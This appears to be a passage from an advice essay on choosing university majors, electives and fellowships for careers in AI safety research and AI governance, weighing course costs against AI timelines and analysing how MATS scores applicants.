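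The weakness is that people learn a lot of this on the job. Congressional interns see it from the first week, whatever they studied, and many of their competitors have a degree in government. *Degrees for a Policy Career*, from America's Future, a US network of young professionals, says more bluntly that social science and liberal arts degrees "do not signal much of anything to policy employers" unless the applicant can point to articles, internships or other evidence. That is too harsh a judgment of what students learn, but it fits Brundage's account of how he hired.

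International relations is a better choice for someone interested in agreements between governments or competition over chips. The degree is much more distinctive when combined with a foreign language. Horizon's earlier version said that Chinese, Russian or Hindi can be essential for some foreign policy jobs, and few computer science graduates speak one of these.

British students can start a law degree straight from school, while Americans normally study law after a bachelor's degree in another subject, so an American who wants to be a lawyer can major in almost anything. A lawyer can tell whether an existing statute covers AI, or whether a new rule would survive in court. 80,000 Hours gives administrative law, the law on what government agencies may do, as an example of useful expertise. But the Horizon Institute for Public Service puts tuition at the most expensive American law schools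 at nearly $70,000 a year, and says that going to law school to put off a career decision is a common mistake. It makes more sense for an undergraduate to keep their grades high enough for law school than to commit to going.

### Philosophy

Philosophy students spend much of their degree working out exactly where an argument fails and explaining it in writing, and policy analysts do something similar with draft laws. Parsons (2026), in *A Career in Technology Policy*, credits academic study with teaching him to read quickly and deeply, ask productive questions and criticise arguments fairly. Some of his best graduate classes taught spoken presentation, including how to lengthen or shorten a summary with almost no warning. History or political science could teach the same skills, so they are a reason to study philosophy but not much of a reason to choose it over the other humanities.

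*Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (Mohammad, Detrow and Yu, 2026) reports that a growing number of AI labs are recruiting philosophers. The labs want people trained in logic, ethics and argument to help shape how models reason, communicate and avoid manipulating users. They sometimes make offers before graduation, according to the University of Richmond's *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (2026), a careers-office summary of an article in The Economist. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) lists several philosophers in such roles, including Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith at Anthropic and Iason Gabriel at Google DeepMind.

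Students should be careful about drawing conclusions from a list of philosophers who got these jobs, because it doesn't show how many tried, and some of the best known, including Askell, have doctorates. Moneywise, a personal finance site, reports that philosophy graduates had lower unemployment than computer science graduates in 2024, but advises against choosing the degree on the basis of that trend. These figures count any job, so they are only a reason not to dismiss the degree as useless.

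Philosophy graduates could also move into conceptual safety research, where questions such as what it would mean for an AI system to be honest are partly philosophical. An Oxford philosophy graduate who had worked as a programmer for five years asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how to do this. To the graduate, papers in the area seemed to require mathematics and statistics but to be closer to philosophy in method. The graduate expected to be able to learn the mathematics, though more slowly than many people in the field. This route may well work for someone with a first-class degree and years of programming experience, but most philosophy graduates would start with neither.

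A student of philosophy, neuroscience and cognition in Magdeburg, Germany, asked whether to switch to a degree in AI and cognitive science. One respondent guessed, using an admittedly made-up number, that an AI degree would be about ten times as valuable for technical safety research if the student was equally suited to both. The respondent thought that plenty of philosophers and cognitive scientists already wanted to help and had trouble finding useful work, but would not have made the same claim about governance. *Brain enthusiasts in AI Safety*, a post for people drawn to the field by an interest in minds, also concludes that contributors need solid coding skills and at least basic mathematics. The labs' later hiring suggests that philosophers now have more to do than the respondent saw, but it is mainly evidence about work on model behaviour. A philosophy degree alone is still poor preparation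 for a job that requires machine learning or proofs.

Joint degrees can reduce this problem. Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg now offers a 180-credit bachelor's degree that combines philosophy, neuroscience and AI, according to its *Philosophy* page. Students take 65 credits in philosophy and 35 in an introduction to neuroscience and AI that includes computer science and statistics. They take 30 more in either neuroscience or AI, and the remaining 50 go to options, an internship and a thesis. Someone who chose AI would have a reasonable technical background for governance, though less than a computer science graduate applying for the same research job.

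### Technical graduates who move into policy

Technical graduates have the opposite problem. Emmy Ly, a security engineer with a degree in information systems, described moving from engineering into policy for TechCongress (2025), an organisation that brings technologists into Congress, after a communications internship there. Ly advised picking a policy area narrow enough to master, reading about it every week, starting to write before feeling ready, and getting to know people across political lines. None of this advice is technical, and Ly assumes that engineers already have the technical knowledge and mostly lack the habits of policy work.

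The account is encouraging, but Ly had more than a degree when she got in. She had already worked in the executive and judicial branches and had spent years on cybersecurity and AI policy with nonprofits. A computer science student who has written nothing about policy is in a weaker position.

Still, some governance jobs suit a technical graduate better than anyone else. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models for national security risks and develops standards for measuring what they can do. Its staff need to know whether a test measures the danger it is supposed to. America's Future considers a technical degree with good grades a sign of logical thinking and work ethic, but says employers may be curious why an engineer wants to work in policy. It helps to have a good answer ready, and a published article would make that answer more convincing.

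### Fellowships and students outside the US

Some fellowship recruiters put little weight on an applicant's major. The 2027 Horizon Fellowship, described in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), places people in Washington policy jobs and requires no policy experience. Applicants can show that they know a technology through coursework, jobs, research, policy writing or serious self-study, and past fellows include engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors. Students and recent graduates can apply as junior fellows, typically with less than three years of full-time work and no PhD. Junior fellows spend six months at a think tank on a base salary of $78,000, but they can't be placed in Congress or federal agencies. Applications closed on 30 August 2026.

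Horizon's part-time online Career Accelerator requires even less, with no minimum education or work experience, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). It does look for good writing and some earlier engagement with AI or policy. It can't sponsor visas, so it generally expects applicants to already have permission to work in the US.

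For students from outside the US, citizenship may matter more than the choice between economics and philosophy. Most US federal jobs require US citizenship, though many think tanks hire non-citizens. A British student could aim for an organisation such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which advises the UK government on extreme risks, including those from AI. According to the *Opportunities Board*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research nonprofit, also ran a fellowship that fellows could do remotely, in Washington or in London. It paid $18,000 and had a deadline of 27 September 2026. British students usually have less room than Americans to add courses from other departments, so those aiming for these jobs may do better with a joint degree, or may have to learn the second subject in their own time.

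## Electives, early research and the dispute over how much the major matters

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, thinks students can mostly choose a major by convenience, whereas the usual advice assumes the choice has a large effect. In *Advice for Entering AI Safety Research*, posted in June 2023 under the name scasper, he recommends majoring in whatever requires the fewest unwanted courses, and getting a minor only by accident. He writes that good classes train people to think but most of what they teach won't be useful later, and that papers help a researcher more than grades do.

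Casper more or less followed this advice himself. *Stephen M. Casper* (Abugov and Shang, 2020), a profile in Harvard's student newspaper, describes him as a statistics major who was "for all intents and purposes" a computer scientist. He went on to a computer science PhD at MIT, and says the statistics degree never closed any doors. But statistics includes much of the theory behind machine learning, and Casper had written deep learning papers for a few years before he applied. His success is therefore much weaker evidence for the advice than the success of a history major with no papers would be.

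He suggests learning generic prerequisites from free online courses, which seems to conflict with Todd's view that technical skills are the hardest to learn outside a university. They may both be right, since it is much easier to teach yourself introductory calculus than three years of mathematics.

Casper also tells students not to aim for straight As. He once thought he could take hard classes, get great grades and do great research all at once, but he couldn't. His advice is reasonable for a future researcher with a paper to show, but risky for someone applying to law school or a policy master's programme, where grades count for more.

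Nikola Jurković, who was active in Harvard's AI safety club, judged majors mainly by how much time they would leave for safety research. He ruled out computer science and statistics because both had several time-consuming requirements that didn't seem relevant. Instead, he designed his own major, which Harvard allows some students to do, and he estimates that this gave him hundreds of extra hours for safety work. He spent them on research supervised by graduate students, a part-time job in the field and organising other students.

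He avoided nearly all time-consuming courses except obviously useful ones, such as linear algebra and introductory statistics. He now thinks he overcorrected a bit, and regrets not taking more advanced statistics, which his work sometimes requires. At another university he would probably have chosen applied mathematics, which looks credible on a CV and doesn't have very heavy requirements, or perhaps computer science.

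Both of these sceptics about the major chose, or would have chosen, a quantitative one. They disagree with the usual advice mostly about how much time a student should spend on the degree.

### The cost of a course

Jurković's argument depends on how long a career the student expects to have. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* quotes him as saying that if AI is about to automate your career, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career".

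If a course takes 150 hours, including homework and revision, it equals about 0.2% of an 80,000-hour career, or 1.5% of a 10,000-hour career (five years of full-time work). Ten unwanted courses would equal 1.9% of the longer career and 15% of the shorter one.

A course can also make later work better. If it takes *c* hours out of a total of *T*, and raises the value of each remaining hour by a fraction *g*, it is worth taking when

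g × (T − c) > c

For the 150-hour course, *g* has to be above 0.19% in the long career and above 1.5% in the short one. A good statistics course could easily make an empirical researcher 1.5% more productive, but a course on operating systems, one of those Jurković considered skipping, might not.

Most students don't know how long their career will be. If a student gives the two lengths equal odds, the expected career is 45,000 hours, and the course needs to add only about 0.33%. The possibility of a long career lowers the threshold a lot because the student would have many more hours to use what the course taught. An hour of safety work may be worth more if powerful AI is close. If each hour in the short career is worth five in the long one, the threshold rises to about 0.7%, which is still less than half of what it would be if the student were certain of a short career.

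The calculation assumes that the student would spend the 150 hours on something useful, but many would waste some or all of them. It also treats the benefit as a small, steady gain. One reader of Jurković's account objected that if a person's best chance of helping is an occasional exceptional result, it might make sense to spend half their time on obscure theory that may never prove relevant. This argument is more persuasive for theoretical research than for empirical work, where more of the output comes from running experiments competently.

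### How much weight to give AI timelines

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will be able to do most human work, and some are now very short. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that AI able to replace an AI company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

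A student who starts a four-year degree in autumn 2027 will graduate in 2031. If these forecasts are right, research jobs would be gone by then, whatever the student's major, and anything useful the student did would have to happen very early in the degree. The choice of major can help their career only if AI progress is slower than forecast, so it makes sense to choose the major for the slower scenarios and use spare time during the degree to prepare for the fast ones.

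Forecasts have also shifted in less time than a student would need to switch majors. Less than three months before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, gave only a 50% chance that the AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The main reason for the change was an outside estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. Under Kokotajlo's model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance.

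Jurković has changed his mind too. His *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, from December 2024, put his median date for AI that could do 95% of remote work three years away. In February 2026 he moved it to the end of 2029, and that November he moved it back to around the end of 2027. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes a similar reversal among experts more broadly and gives reasons long timelines are still possible.

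In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd argued that not everyone has to plan for the shortest timeline. He described scenarios ranging from AGI by 2029 to decades of slow progress, and said people should weigh the urgency of the risk against the stage of their career. A senior official has influence now, while an 18-year-old will probably have much more in ten years than they do now, if there is still useful work for people to do.

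### Why an easier major may be better than leaving

If courses take so much time, leaving university might seem better than choosing an easier major. Jurković thinks he would probably have left by his third year if he had been American. As an international student, he needed a bachelor's degree to stay in the country, so he looked for the major that would waste the least time. Students who might want a PhD have a similar reason to finish.

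When friends asked whether they should drop out, Jurković asked what they would do instead. He encouraged them to leave for a full-time safety job, but hesitated if they only planned to study alone and look for work. He calls university a good waiting room, since students can build skills and keep applying without a gap in their CV.

In another discussion, a computing student in Atlanta who had finished one year was thinking of dropping out to work on AI safety. A commenter suggested switching to an easier major first, guessing that the student could average a B+ or A− in mathematics or economics on about 15 hours a week, less than computer science or engineering would take. A student with a gift for mathematics, which most people wouldn't call easy, can finish a problem set quickly, but a large programming project takes many hours however clever the student is. The major that leaves the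 most free time therefore depends partly on the student, and for some students it will be the one the usual advice recommends anyway.

A degree may also become a more valuable signal. In *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development?*, Kuperman (2025) asked whether long investments such as university still made sense. A doctoral student strongly discouraged leaving university without an excellent alternative, partly because AI may make work tests less useful for telling applicants apart, leading employers to rely more on degrees. This is speculation, but hiring does become harder when every applicant can submit competent work.

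### Jobs that don't depend on the major

The major matters least outside research. In the same interview, just after discussing operations, communications, policy and government, Todd said that people without an AI background could get into AI risk work "in just a couple of months". Organisations working on AI risk told 80,000 Hours that they were short of people to manage staff, run accounts and hire, and Todd thinks people could learn those skills in business or almost any other field.

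No step in his plan for making the switch requires a particular degree. The plan starts with a short reading list and an introductory course. The person then works out which kind of role suits them, asks people at the organisations how to help, applies widely and produces a piece of work to show employers.

Todd's claim is easy to misread as advice for students, though. It doesn't mean that a new philosophy graduate could become a machine learning researcher in a few months. An accountant who moves into AI safety in two months already has years of accounting experience. An 80,000 Hours adviser thinks driven people from many backgrounds can make the switch within three months, but warns that those without relevant experience may first need a year in another job.

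### What one fellowship scores

MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. In an analysis that names no author but appears to be its own internal work, MATS (2026) examined how it had chosen its summer 2026 fellows. About 2,200 people applied, roughly 600 reached the stage where mentors ranked candidates, and about 120 received offers. To decide which applicants for empirical research reached that stage, an AI model graded their materials and a formula combined the grades:

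composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is weighted 0.50 for machine learning engineering, 0.30 for software engineering and 0.20 for mathematics. Technical execution makes up 0.35 of the composite, so mathematics makes up 0.35 × 0.20, or 0.07.

A hypothetical applicant who scores 6 out of 10 for research skills, 5 for each kind of engineering, 6 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills has a composite score of 5.87. Two more points in research skills would raise the composite by 1.0, while two more in mathematics would raise it by 0.14.

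MATS also adjusts the research score for relevance, multiplying it by 1.0 if the applicant's experience closely matches the projects they applied for, 0.85 if it is in a neighbouring area and 0.60 if it is distant. An excellent record in a distant field, scored 8, counts as 4.8, which is less than a decent but directly relevant record scored 6. A project outside AI safety therefore earns less credit at MATS, though Casper is right that it can teach someone to do research.

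MATS chose these weights by judgement. Its *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* instead calculated which weights best predicted whether any mentor would rank an applicant. It used data on 480 applicants, of whom mentors ranked 65.

| Attribute | Weight MATS used | Weight fitted to mentors' rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 0.500 | 0.571 |
| Machine learning engineering | 0.175 | 0.000 |
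| Software engineering | 0.105 | 0.148 |
| Mathematics | 0.070 | 0.234 |
| Soft skills | 0.150 | 0.047 |

Mathematics counts for much more in the fitted weights, though research skills still count for more than twice as much as mathematics. This is limited evidence for studying mathematics, because the fitted weights may not predict mentors' choices any better than the original formula. When one applicant was ranked by a mentor and another was not, the original formula gives the ranked applicant the higher score 67% of the time and the fitted weights do so 71% of the time, but the margins of error overlap. Weighting all five attributes equally does about as well as the original formula.

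The zero for machine learning engineering is also suspicious. It may partly reflect overlap with the scores for software engineering and mathematics. Nearly all these applicants had already passed a cutoff on the composite, so those with weak engineering were usually strong in something else. This makes engineering look less useful than it is.

MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* also found that mentors in different areas want different things. Mentors in interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models, gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, while those working on how to control and oversee AI systems preferred software engineering and soft skills. These differences, which a single average can hide, roughly fit the earlier comparison of mathematics and computer science.

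MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared applications for three earlier rounds with the ratings mentors later gave the fellows. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings, and these figures may be too high because each round had fewer than 70 fellows in the comparison. No feature was a strong predictor in all three rounds, but a publication record was the most consistent. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with the ratings. The comparison leaves out everyone MATS rejected, so it can't show that people who fail the test would do just as well.

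The major affects the result even though the formula doesn't score it directly. A computer science student gets practice in software engineering from coursework, and a mathematics student has more chance to raise the mathematics score. Either may find it easier than a political science student to join a machine learning lab, which helps the research score most of all. A major with few requirements could also help if the student uses the free time for research.

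### Electives that fill the gaps

Whatever the major, a few well-chosen courses can cover most of what it lacks:

- Mathematics: applied statistics, machine learning, and a software engineering course in which students build something large.
- Computer science: proof-based linear algebra, a second course in probability, and statistics that covers the design of experiments.
- Physics: formal statistics, machine learning, and data structures or software engineering.
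- Economics: programming and machine learning, plus real analysis for anyone considering a doctorate.
- Political science: statistics, introductory programming, and a course on how AI systems work.
- Philosophy: probability, linear algebra and programming for technical work, or economics and a course on government for policy.

Someone with room for only one elective should probably choose machine learning, or statistics if they already know machine learning. Jurković missed advanced statistics after leaving it out, and a Canadian computer science graduate who replied to him found much of their mathematics minor valuable, but much less of the computing. (The computing had been easier, so it helped them finish sooner.)

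*What subjects should I study in university to prepare for alignment research?* adds neuroscience, evolution, ethics and information theory (the mathematics of storing and transmitting information). These are good choices for someone whose research question needs them, but they shouldn't replace statistics. The same page warns against studying more and more without getting closer to the work itself, and recommends working backwards from the final goal to what it requires.

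### Getting research experience as an undergraduate

Research assistantships are the most direct way to start doing research. A student can ask a professor or graduate student for a small part of an existing project, and Casper thinks it is probably good for beginners to work on other people's ideas. Ideally the mentor is working on the same project, though regular meetings with someone less involved can also help. Well-known researchers often don't answer emails from strangers, so writing to doctoral students is more likely to work. Casper advises students to start looking in November for summer positions.

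Doing research through a course project takes less extra time than a separate project, because the student has to do the coursework anyway. In a machine learning class that ends with an open project, the student can repeat a published safety experiment and change one part of it. If the result is interesting, they can continue after the class, and even a failed attempt shows them what the work is like.

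A thesis is often the largest piece of research an undergraduate can do. Casper described his own thesis in an interview with Effective Thesis, an organisation that coaches students on research. He studied how one AI agent can learn behaviour that makes another fail, as in a two-player video game. The project followed up on earlier safety research, which gave him people to contact, and Effective Thesis introduced him to others who could comment on his plans and drafts.

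His main mistake was continuing for a long time with experiments that didn't work. He now recommends starting with the simplest possible experiment and adding complications one at a time. He also wishes he had read more at the start, perhaps 50 papers over a few weeks or months, with notes on each. A student could turn those notes into a survey of the topic, which needs no laboratory and gives a doctoral programme something to judge. Casper says he learned more from co-writing a survey than from anything else he has done, though he did that only after starting his PhD.

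Students at universities with no safety researchers can still find a research topic. Durham AI Safety's *AI safety project support*, a guide from a British student group, lists open problems in interpretability and technical governance and explains how to get free advice or a mentor. For governance students, a thesis on an AI policy question can serve as the writing sample that employers ask for, and it complements a policy internship.

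Summer programmes and fellowships offer mentoring that a student's own university may lack, but it is hard to say how much they help. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* audited 17 of them, including MATS, and found that none published a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants. Selection bias could therefore explain some or all of their alumni's success.

Applicants who don't get in should consider reapplying. MATS found that returning applicants did better than first-timers, mostly because more of them passed the early stages. Some had probably improved since they first applied, and others may have been more determined. References from people at AI safety organisations were the strongest kind in the selection data, so a small project with a researcher at one could help a second application more than another term of high grades.
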